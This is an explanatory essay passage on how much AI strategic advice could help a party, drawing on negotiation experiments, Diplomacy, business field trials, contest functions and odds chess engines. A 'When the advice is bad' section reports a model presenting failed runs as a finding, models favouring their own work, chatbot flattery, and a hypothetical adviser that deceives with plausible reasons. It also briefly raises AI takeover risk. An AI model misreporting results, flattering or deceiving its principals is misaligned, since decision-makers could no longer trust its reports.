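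A tough negotiator may also reach fewer deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, while agents with more dominant instructions got more out of the deals they made. An adviser has to judge in each case whether reaching a deal matters more than getting better terms. If A can't govern without the small party, failing to reach a deal is far worse for it than conceding one ministry too many.

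### Bargaining among three

There is much less evidence about coalitions, which involve at least three parties. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a game in groups of three, trading coloured chips. Each player valued the chips differently and did not know how the others valued them. Players could use an AI that recommended trades, one that commented on their own proposals, or one that traded for them.

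The AI's proposals created more total value than the players' own. But when it only recommended or commented, people often changed or ignored its suggestions, and the groups' total gains did not rise significantly. Total gains did rise when players could let the AI trade for them. The players who were not using it gained too, by 21.6 percent.

A deal's strategic value to the leader depends on who else benefits. If A finds a deal that also helps the small party, the small party has a reason to accept, and B gets nothing. But a deal that helps B as much as A gives A no strategic advantage.

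Some models miss even obvious compromises. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one model represented three groups. One copy proposed a plan, which passed only if all three voted for it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first group proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group voted no, so the first group got only 41. Another available plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the first group more than the second group's plan and left all three better off than a failed vote.

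This was typical of the 60 such games. The group that stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended with one. Choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time. A small change, letting the proposer see how many groups would gain from each option, removed much of the problem and raised the number of games that ended with such a plan to 31. The model, Qwen3-Next-80B, is well behind the best models of December 2026.

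This mistake was damaging because every group had to agree. Ali also had an older model, GPT-4.1, play similar games in which two votes out of three were enough to pass an offer. In the games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off. Most parliaments work by majority, so A can ignore B as long as the small party agrees. A would need a better adviser for a three-party coalition or a military alliance, where any partner can walk out.

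## Whether decision-makers follow the advice

Advice has no effect until a decision-maker accepts it and an organisation carries it out. If an AI strategist works out a good offer for the small party, A's chair still has to agree to make it, and A's negotiators have to present it as planned. Suppose the chair accepts 60 percent of the AI's good advice and the staff carry out 70 percent of what the chair accepts. Uptake, the share of good advice that is carried out, is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent. If following all of the advice would have raised A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, A might gain only about four of those ten points. A human campaign manager whose advice was half as valuable would help A about as much if A followed 85 percent of it.

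### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman contrast two ways a company could use AI for strategy. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision, perhaps suggests one, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Managers can check that reasoning and decide for themselves. An AI chief executive chooses a whole long-term strategy that has no short justification and pays off only if the company sticks to it, so people have to follow it on trust. Similarly, a chess program might sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible sequence of replies, and the only full explanation is a tree of moves too large for anyone to read.

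Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that a sensible board would trust an AI this much, because people cannot even agree on how good human chief executives are. Their examples are Jack Welch of General Electric, whose record is still hard to judge in hindsight, and Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT. An AI might instead have superhuman gut feelings that it could not explain but that kept turning out to be right, though Barak and Edelman saw no evidence of this in 2022. They also say that great executives' gut feelings are more often about what to prioritise, such as market share over short-term profit, than about particular decisions.

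If A's chair can easily follow the reasoning behind a piece of advice, A's own staff might have thought of it too. Advice far beyond human understanding may be the most valuable, but it is also the hardest to accept. If AlphaGo had only been advising a human professional against Lee Sedol, the professional might well have refused to play its strange fifth-line move.

Suppose the AI makes ten proposals. Seven are sensible improvements worth half a seat each. The other three are worth three seats each, but they are so strange that nobody at headquarters can see why they would help. If the chair accepts all seven sensible proposals but has only a one in ten chance of accepting each strange one, then on average A follows 73 percent of the advice but gains only 4.4 of the 12.5 possible seats, or about 35 percent.

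Decision-makers may be able to check advice they could not have come up with themselves, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman point out that it took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. An AI might likewise explain a plan that no person could have devised. People could even accept a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read in full, because a computer could check every step. But an election plan rests on guesses about what voters and rivals will do, and no program can check those. The chair can confirm that the plan is consistent and that A can afford it, but not that B will react as the AI expects.

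### Advice at the Diplomacy board

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, measured how people respond to advice from a strong AI. They turned Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, into an adviser that watched a person's game and suggested moves and messages. Forty-one people played twelve games, for a total of 1,070 player turns. Some were veterans, while others had never played and did not know the rules. On each turn, the researchers chose at random whether a player would get advice on moves, on messages, on both or on neither. Players turned down most of it:

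| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6 percent of 872 | 6.3 percent of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4 percent of 2,807 | 3.4 percent of 2,912 |

These rates probably understate how much the advice mattered. On average, 80 percent of the novices' moves at the start of a turn already matched the AI's, so they often had little advice left to accept. Players also reworded parts of the suggested messages. Gu and colleagues think that reading the advice can help even someone who doesn't follow it.

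In a statistical model of supply centres gained each turn, novices with advice did about as well as veterans. Players did best with both kinds of advice, while advice on messages alone was associated with slightly worse results. Novices received both kinds in five games. One novice was eliminated early, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with.

The sample was only twelve games, and the effects were small. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 supply centres a turn, or one centre every twenty turns. The type of advice also changed from turn to turn, so a good suggestion on one turn could have helped a player on the next, when they had none.

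Cicero also played for itself in these games and won eight of the twelve. Only two to five of the seven players in each game were human, so Cicero probably held several seats at once, which makes its eight wins less impressive. Still, one would expect this result if some of the value of Cicero's advice was lost when people decided how to use it.

Refusing advice was sometimes the right choice. One player, as Italy, had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, the AI suggested feigning ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey for military support and kept Warsaw.

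### Business owners and managers

The best field evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. The researchers gave 322 small business owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and compared them with 318 owners who did not get it. They surveyed everyone's revenue and profit four times after the assistant became available. On average, the assistant made no clear difference (p = 0.32).

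That average combined two opposite effects. Otis and colleagues found that owners whose businesses had already been doing well did just over 15 percent better with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after a correction for the number of tests.

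The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners tended to follow generic or misleading suggestions. Otis and colleagues illustrate this with an owner who could cut prices, which would reduce profits, or rent out new gaming accessories, which would increase them. When an adviser's suggestions vary this much in quality, a decision-maker who accepts more of them may end up worse off.

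Research in other settings has found the opposite. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, AI assistance raised customers' ratings of the weaker service staff and lowered their ratings of the best, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). In Diplomacy, too, the novices caught up. Otis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because running a business is less well defined than these tasks. On a well-defined task, the AI's suggestions tend to be all good or all bad, so it matters little which a person picks, whereas a business owner has to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

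If this is right, the value of a decision-maker's own judgement depends on how reliable the adviser is. GPT-4 in 2023 was far from being an AI strategist. A much better adviser would make fewer harmful suggestions, and a decision-maker who kept overruling it might do worse than one who always followed it, but they would first have to know that the adviser was that good.

AI advice can also make people more confident without making them better at strategy. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an online experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem with no AI, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system built to guide people through forming and testing a theory of how a business creates value. Managers with either AI became more confident. Experts rated the strategies written with GPT-4o modestly higher on average. Aristotle did not improve the average rating, but it helped experienced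 managers without making them overconfident. Highly educated managers, such as those with PhDs, became more confident but did not produce better strategies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) reports that evaluators gave business plans written by AI about the same scores as plans by entrepreneurs applying to a leading start-up programme. Investors might therefore have been as willing to back the AI's plans as the entrepreneurs'. But expert ratings are an imperfect measure of whether a business would make money, because a plan can impress evaluators and still fail.

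### When advice needs authority behind it

Even if A's chair accepts the advice, four hundred other people have to act on it. Joshua Gans's *AI as Strategist* (2025), an economics paper with the same title as Mazarr's, models how a strategist gets an organisation to follow a plan. In the model, a strategist with formal authority over a decision makes it. A strategist without that authority can only announce a recommendation, which the person in charge of the decision follows with probability ρ and otherwise relies on their own judgement.

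Suppose the strategist is right with probability *s* and the person in charge is right with probability *m*. Without authority, the chance of a right decision is ρ*s* + (1 − ρ)*m*. With authority, it is simply *s*. If A's AI is right 90 percent of the time about where to send canvassers, and a district organiser is right 60 percent of the time, the results are:

| How often the organiser follows the AI | Chance of a right decision without authority | What authority would add |
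|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 72 percent | 18 points |
| 90 percent | 87 percent | 3 points |

Authority is therefore worth most when people don't believe the strategist. Gans assumes that people will agree with an AI more often where there is plenty of data, because it can show them why it is right. In one of his invented examples, managers follow an AI's advice on the supply chain 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a human strategist. On whether to enter a new market, they follow the AI 40 percent of the time and the human 80 percent. So an AI strategist needs the least formal authority where people can see that its analysis is better. Authority also adds little where the AI has almost no data, because its judgement is then not worth imposing. It adds most in between, where the AI's judgement is already good but the AI cannot yet convince people of that.

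These conclusions depend on assumptions about what AI is good at, which Gans himself calls a caricature. A future AI might be just as good at judging new markets, but it would have trouble proving that it was, and the model would still apply.

In the model, a strategist can also add value by making separate decisions fit together, without being better at any single one. If A's leaflets promise lower taxes while its candidates promise new hospitals, A may lose votes even though either message could have worked alone. Gans suggests that AI could be unusually good at preventing this, because it could explain the plan to every manager at once, which no chief executive has time to do. But for party A this conflicts with secrecy, because four hundred people would then know the plan.

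### Two ladders

Barak and Edelman expect boards to want reasons for an AI's advice. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, argues that organisations care more about results and may hand a decision to an AI that nobody understands if they can see that it performs well. The essay therefore separates how difficult a strategic question is from how much freedom an organisation gives AI to answer it, and describes each as a four-step ladder.

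The causal ladder ranks questions by the reasoning they require. For party A, they might be:

1. What will happen to our vote if present trends continue?
2. What will happen if we double our advertising, as we have done before?
3. What would happen if we copied a method that we have never tried from a party abroad?
4. What kind of party could win over people who have never voted?

Each question is harder than the last because there is less past experience to learn from. There may be no useful data on the fourth until somebody launches the new kind of party and sees what happens.

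The delegation ladder describes the AI's role, by analogy with a human career:

| Role | What the AI does | Example in party A |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Collects and summarises information | Reads the local newspapers |
| Associate | Proposes options for people to choose from | Drafts three possible answers to a rumour |
| Unit manager | Makes repeated decisions within fixed limits | Moves advertising money between districts, up to a weekly cap |
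| Chief executive | Makes or proposes the largest commitments | Chooses a coalition partner |

An AI strategist in the first two roles only gives advice. Once it becomes a unit manager, the chair no longer has to approve each suggestion, so nearly 100 percent of the AI's suggestions are followed for the decisions it controls.

How far an organisation will hand decisions to AI depends on four conditions. Results must come in often enough to show how well the AI is doing. Mistakes must be limited or reversible. People must be able to define success in a way that the AI can't game. And someone must be accountable when things go wrong. Stock trading met these conditions well enough that competition quickly led firms to hand trading decisions to machines once they could measure how much better the machines were.

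Most decisions that people call strategic fail to meet several of these conditions. Suppose A wants to know whether the AI's strangest proposals succeed 70 percent of the time or only 50 percent. It would have to try about 40 of them to have a good chance of telling the difference. That might take a week with advertisements, but it would take more than a century with coalition talks, which happen once after each election.

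Combined with Gans's model, this means that organisations will be most willing to give AI formal authority where that authority adds least, because people already follow the advice when good results are easy to see. Authority would add more where results are hard to see, but nobody has good grounds for granting it there. A chair could still give the AI the final decision on coalition talks, but would have to do so without good evidence that it decides well.

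### When the advice is bad

Caution about AI advice is reasonable because the best models still make serious mistakes in open-ended work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement.

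GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would be especially dangerous in a strategist. It ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. If A's AI made the same kind of mistake with a poll, it might tell the chair that young voters had lost interest in politics when the survey had failed to load on their phones.

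Newer models still have this problem. Hong repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The models tended to rely on their first attempt at a research task, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. If the chair asked the AI to choose between its own plan and a better one from the campaign manager, it could therefore choose its own. The two leading models were also 17 points apart on this work, although they roughly tie on Epoch's general capability index, so a group that picks its adviser by general test scores may not get the best one.

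The remaining weaknesses are also harder to spot. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, considers it almost a limited kind of AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. A chair can have someone check the facts in a memo, but will find it much harder to notice that the AI focused mostly on the wrong problem.

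Flattery makes people more willing to accept advice but makes the advice less useful. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. If A's chair already wants an early election and the AI finds good reasons for one, the chair will gladly follow the advice, but A will do no better than without the AI. The result could resemble that of the highly educated managers in *Beyond Black Boxes*, who gained confidence but not quality, although nothing in the experiment suggests that the AI flattered them. A chair can guard against flattery by asking for the best case against a plan before revealing which side they favour.

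An AI adviser's recommendations may also serve goals other than its user's. In the Diplomacy experiment, a player might say they hoped to ally with a neighbour, and Cicero might still recommend moves the neighbour would see as hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served the goals Cicero would have had in that position more than the player's own. Nobody had designed Cicero to deceive anyone, but it had learned to play Diplomacy well rather than to help a person who would give up some points for a friendship.

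The player could see that these moves were hostile and refuse them. A more capable adviser with aims of its own, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, could offer a plausible reason for every step. In experiments, AI already argues better than champion debaters in text, and participants hardly noticed when its claims were false. A convincing explanation is therefore weaker evidence of good advice from an AI strategist than from a campaign manager. The chair would do better to ask for predictions that can soon be checked, such as how B's poll numbers will move next week, and keep a record of them. Even a good record wouldn't rule out deception, because the adviser could be honest about the polls and still mislead the chair about the coalition.

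### Whether competition forces leaders to delegate

The usual objection to this caution is that a group that insists on understanding every decision will lose to one that doesn't. Barak and Edelman argue that AI takeover becomes a serious danger only if companies and countries that restrict themselves to AI with short-term goals fall far behind those that let AI pursue long-term ones. They doubt this will happen, for the same reason they doubt the value of brilliant long-range plans.

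Chess seems to support the reply. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind released AlphaZero in 2017, presumably because the human partner no longer added anything. If the same happens in strategy, a chair who overrules the AI will eventually put the group at a disadvantage.

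But about twenty years passed between Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and AlphaZero, and party A has only one year before B gets the same AI. Chess players could also play as many games as they liked and count who had won. Competitors hand decisions to machines quickly when everyone can see the results, as they did in stock trading. After Epoch found that Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, it dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

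Competition is an unreliable guide to how much to delegate when results are rare and depend heavily on luck. Suppose ten parties, each in a close two-party race, hand their whole campaign to an AI that adds nothing. About five will win anyway, and other parties may copy them. Competition can then lead groups to delegate too much as easily as it can put those that delegate too little at a disadvantage.

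The pressure to follow the AI's advice without checking it is also weaker while only one side has the AI. Mazarr worries about leaders who are afraid to interrupt a rapid exchange between AI strategists, but such an exchange requires an AI on both sides. As long as B's managers work at human speed, A's chair can usually take a day to question a proposal and still answer before B does. The chair can no longer count on having that time once B has the same AI and is willing to follow its advice without checking.

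Whether the chair follows the advice also depends on A's position in the race. If A is ten points behind in October, the chair has little to lose by trying a plan that nobody at headquarters understands. If A is comfortably ahead, even an adviser with an excellent record will struggle to persuade the chair to take the risk.

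## What the advice has to work with

The value of advice depends on how far good strategy can replace money, people, weapons and legal authority. Even if A's chair accepted every good recommendation and the staff carried each one out perfectly, A would still have only $50 million and four hundred people. Against a rival with the same means, better advice might well decide the election. If B had $500 million, a friendly television network and control of the interior ministry, the same advice might make no difference.

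### A formula for contests

The most common contest function comes from a 1980 article by the economist Gordon Tullock about rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning favours instead of producing anything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the same idea covers battles, election campaigns, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. In Tullock's version, each side's odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources, raised to a power. Hirshleifer mentions that one could also multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how effective they are, which is a natural place to put advice. The leader's chance of winning is then

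(*aR*)ᵐ / ((*aR*)ᵐ + 1)

Here *R* is the leader's resources divided by its rival's, and *a* is how much the advice multiplies the effect of the leader's resources. The exponent *m* is how sharply the contest favours the stronger side. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes it as a measure of noise. When *m* is close to zero, the contest is a lottery, and when *m* is very large, the stronger side is almost certain to win.

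Suppose the AI makes A's resources 20 percent more effective, so *a* is 1.2. If A and B have equal resources and *m* is 5, then (*aR*)ᵐ is 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. A's chance is then 2.49 / 3.49, or about 71 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured *a* or *m* for AI advice.

| A's resources | Advice | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B's | No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% |
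| Equal to B's | AI, *a* = 1.2 | 55% | 71% | 97% |
| Half of B's | No AI | 33% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| Half of B's | AI, *a* = 1.2 | 37.5% | 7% | Almost 0 |

Modest advice can therefore decide a winner-take-all contest between evenly matched sides, but it can leave a lopsided contest unchanged. It also does little for a side that is already far ahead. If A had twice B's resources and *m* were 5, A would win 97 percent of the time without the AI and 99 percent with it.

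To match a rival with more resources, the leader needs *a* to equal 1/*R*. For example, a group with a tenth of its rival's resources has to get ten times as much out of each dollar. Christiano's 10,000-fold estimate for outcompeting the world is this calculation with a very small *R*.

Hirshleifer notes that the formula's result can also stand for a share of the prize, as well as a chance of winning it. A 55 percent chance of winning an election is a small advantage, but 55 percent of the vote in a two-party race is a comfortable victory. Even if money and staff affect votes only weakly, a small difference in votes can therefore decide who gets complete control of the government.

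### Where the formula can mislead

The contrast in the table depends on advice working like extra money. Jia and colleagues also give a version in which one side's edge multiplies its odds directly, instead of multiplying its resources before the exponent applies. An edge of 1.2 then gives A a 55 percent chance in an even contest, whatever *m* is. The table's version fits advice that saves money, such as a plan that lets A reach as many voters for $50 million as B reaches for $60 million. The other version might fit a better slogan that no amount of spending could have produced.

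Hirshleifer thought the ratio of the two sides' resources was often the wrong measure. Under Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing must lose everything, yet countries that surrender usually keep something. He proposed a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources, in which A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*C*ʙ − *C*ᴀ))), where *C*ᴀ and *C*ʙ are what A and B commit and *k* is how much each extra unit counts. Suppose *k* is 0.04 and the units are millions of dollars. If each side has $5 million and advice makes A's money 20 percent more effective, A's chance is 51 percent. With $50 million each it is 60 percent, and with $500 million each it is 98 percent. In this version the same advice helps more in a bigger contest, because 20 percent of a larger sum is a larger difference.

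He expected the ratio to fit a clash on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference fits better where the loser can retreat to safety, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Most politics looks more like the second case. In the example, a party with no money would still have a 12 percent chance against B's $50 million, and none of that chance would come from good advice.

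The resources each side commits also depend on how much it wants to win. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 and the second commits nothing, because fighting would use more resources than it could expect to gain. An AI strategist could look for contests that a richer rival would not bother to fight. For example, A could concentrate on districts that B's donors don't care about.

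*R* may also change during the lead. Suppose a company has half its rival's resources, and AI advice lets it grow 5 percent a month faster. After three months it has 58 percent of what the rival has, and after a year 90 percent. With *a* at 1.2 and *m* at 5, its chance rises from 7 percent to 14 percent after three months and 59 percent after a year. The "enormous" answer is based on a small edge growing this way, which requires both unusually fast growth and enough time before the rival catches up in AI.

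Legal authority fits the formula worst. If A has 45 of 100 seats in parliament, it cannot pass a law that B's other 55 members oppose, and using the 45 seats 20 percent better doesn't turn them into 54. The adviser has to bring six members over to A's side. A government can sign decrees and appoint judges, but an opposition party cannot, however well it plans, because advice only multiplies the authority a group already has and the opposition has none of this kind.

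### Playing without a queen

Chess offers a direct measure of how much skill can replace resources, because a strong player can give odds, which means starting the game without some pieces. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, described playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Chess ratings predict results, and a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker. titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, which gives the human one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. The results at odds were very different:

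- Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten.
- Without its two bishops, it lost about half.
- Without a rook, it lost about 2 percent. titotal needed some 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win.

titotal won by trading pieces. With a queen missing, the human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, which is 30 percent more. If they exchange all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, or 50 percent more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it sat in a corner for most of the game. Stockfish could do its damage before the rook came into play, as a fast-moving party might before a larger rival had got its volunteers onto the streets.

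titotal concluded that some disadvantage in resources is too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. Readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a copy of the essay with a long discussion, objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. It therefore never sets a trap that a perfect player would avoid, even when the person across the board would almost certainly fall into it. A strong human giving odds does the opposite and complicates the position until the weaker player makes a mistake.

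### An engine that expects mistakes

Volunteers in an offshoot of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have since built engines that do this. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, tunes the engines and runs them on his home computers. He says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers train them on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which a normal version of Leela plays a piece down against programs that imitate human players.

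*Search-contempt* (2025) explains that before 2023, even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Now they can compete with masters and grandmasters. At each rating below, a human should score half the points against the engine. The ratings come from *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a forum discussion, for queen odds, and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) for the rest. An international master is typically rated about 2400. Magnus Carlsen, the best player in the world, was rated 2853 when titotal wrote.

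| Engine starts without | Human's time for the game | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | About 2550 |
| Queen | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, or 5 minutes | About 2350 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | About 2900 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | About 2400 |
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | About 2600 |

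The estimate for slow games at rook odds rests largely on the tournament in Jerusalem, where the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, and it played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on one graphics card. Every human who won scored at least 97 percent on an online measure of accuracy, and some who scored more than 90 percent lost.

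Top grandmasters lose fast games too. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when the engine started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a match of even faster games against an engine with no queen. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) described a contest in which the engine started without its queen and the human without one knight. Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead under the contest's slower time limit, winning 20 to 14 after losing on his first day.

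Online results may somewhat overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people move on to a harder handicap once they start winning, while people who keep losing find it interesting and keep playing. Many players also copy the engine's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The tournament in Jerusalem avoided most of these problems.

Even so, these results overturn much of titotal's. A person rated 1100 could beat Stockfish nine times in ten when it played without its queen, but it takes someone rated over 2300 to break even with the specialised engine in blitz. Part of the difference comes from the faster time control, and most of the rest probably comes from the engine's ability to account for human mistakes. Searching for too long can make the engine play worse, because it finds clever replies that a human would miss and abandons its own traps. The developers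 therefore limit it to about 800 positions a move at queen odds. An AI strategist that planned for a perfect rival might likewise overestimate B's managers and settle for a respectable campaign that had no hope of winning.

### What the engine's skill is worth in pieces

The contest function can roughly express these results. An engine without its queen has 30 points of material to its opponent's 39. If the two are then evenly matched, the engine's skill makes up for a ratio of 39/30, so *a* is about 1.3. For a rook the figure is about 1.15, and for a knight 1.08. These multipliers are small, even though the engine would almost never lose to the same people from an equal start, because a little extra material in chess is a large advantage to a player who knows how to use it.

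The engine can give up more material against weaker players and still win. But one reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, took no more than about ten tries to beat an engine playing without its bishops and knights. The reader had learned from books to avoid mistakes and trade pieces when ahead. After those trades, the engine had too few pieces left to create much confusion.

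An extra piece is also worth more to a more skilled player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. An AI strategist would therefore help most against a rival that is rich but badly run. If B has twice A's money and also employs good professionals, the AI's advice can help A much less.

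A weaker player can sometimes avoid losing without playing well. After Nakamura's match, an amateur played 14 games against the engine that starts without a rook. He lost nine but drew five, largely by blocking the position and moving his king back and forth. A government that only needs to keep what it has could do something similar by refusing to negotiate, keeping its troops at home and waiting.

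### One good move between equals

Most of these matches set a superhuman player against a person with more pieces. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied something closer to advice, although every player was a computer. Two copies of Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other with all their pieces. A full-strength copy watched and could tell White what to play, but only once or twice in a game. Without help, White scored an average of 0.51 per game, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

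At each move, the helper estimated how much more its advice would improve the final result if given then rather than later. Advice on one well-timed move raised White's score to 0.71, and advice on two raised it to 0.82. Advice on one randomly chosen move made no noticeable difference, and even advice on five raised the score only to about 0.59. Keren ran a million games for each figure, so these differences are not due to luck.

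This is good news for a leader whose decision-makers reject most advice. If A's chair will take only two recommendations a year from the AI, the right two might provide much of the benefit. But the helper could identify the turning points in a game because it could compare the likely results of White's own move and a stronger one, and A's adviser has no way to make that comparison. Players rated 1500 also make large mistakes that one move can correct, and a well-run party may make fewer mistakes of that kind.

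### Why chess flatters the adviser

Chess results overstate what advice could do for a group like party A. The engine makes its own moves, so nobody rejects them or carries them out badly. It sees the whole board, and it has practised hundreds of thousands of times against imitations of its opponents. It also has many chances to exploit a mistake. In the queen-for-knight contest, people who beat the engine took more than 70 moves on average, while a party may make only a handful of important decisions before an election.

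Having more time to think also helps the weaker player a great deal. Leela's developers estimate that, at rook odds, strong players perform about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to the queenless engine at blitz and beats it when he has more time. A year-long campaign gives B's managers plenty of time to think, except in a sudden crisis. They can also ask colleagues for help, hire the engine's former developers or bring in more money, all of which the rules of chess forbid.

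titotal accepts, however, that hidden information, new technology, defection and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side in real conflicts. Readers of the essay added that chess has few possible moves compared with the world. A clever group with few resources would also avoid an open fight and quietly gather allies and money until it was strong enough. One reader replied that a larger world also brings more uncertainty. Greater intelligence might then help only on average, over a long time, and not in the single contest that matters.

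Both sides have a point, but about different things. Chess exaggerates how reliably the more skilled side wins. It also leaves out recruitment, because a chess player cannot win over the other side's pieces the way Cortés won over the Aztecs' neighbours.

### Consultants, rulers and generals

Evidence about people is less exact, but it comes from real organisations. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large textile firms in India. Consultants spent months helping managers record defects, maintain machines and track stock. Other plants received only a short diagnosis of their problems. The full treatment raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

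In the contest function, a gain of 17 percent would mean that *a* is 1.17, close to the 1.2 in the illustration. Between equal rivals, the firm with the consultants would have a 54 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 69 percent if it is 5 and 96 percent if it is 20. But a weaving plant has no opponent working against it, and the consultants didn't just write a report; they stayed on the factory floor until people had changed how they worked. The practices were also standard elsewhere, so the firms were only catching up with good management.

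*Do Leaders Matter?*, a 2005 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, studied how much rulers affect their countries' economic growth. Countries often change rulers because of how the economy is doing, which makes it hard to tell what the ruler contributed. Jones and Olken therefore looked at 57 rulers who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They estimated that a ruler one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 16 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

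The effect was strongest in autocracies, where few institutions can stop a ruler. This fits the idea that good judgement matters more when it comes with authority. But rulers also differ in honesty and aims, and part of the gap between good and bad autocrats is due to theft, which an adviser can't do much about.

The boldest claim for skill is Stephen Biddle's argument in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many soldiers it has or how modern its weapons are. Since the First World War, successful armies have relied on cover, dispersal, small units that move independently while others pin the enemy down with fire, and defences arranged in depth. In spring 1918, German troops broke through the British lines with hardly any tanks. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but stalled against a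 deep defence.

If Biddle is right, good strategy can make up for a large disadvantage in a battle, but an AI adviser may not be able to supply it. Armies have known the methods he describes for a century, and many still can't use them, because they require long training and junior officers who can be trusted to act alone. An AI could explain the methods to a general in a few minutes, but soldiers would still need years of practice to carry them out.

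Winning battles may not be enough either. Hirshleifer cites research by T. N. Dupuy, who concluded that German units in the Second World War were more effective than Allied ones of the same size. Germany still lost to a coalition with far more people and factories.

### Outside the human range

Like the Swedish test scores, all these comparisons are between people, who may differ from each other much less than an AI would differ from the best human strategist. In chess, on the ratings titotal gives, Stockfish is about 700 points above Carlsen, roughly as far as Carlsen is above an ordinary master. A study of human players could have measured how much a 700-point lead affects results, but only by comparing champions with much weaker players, and nobody could have been sure that the same rule held above the champion's level.

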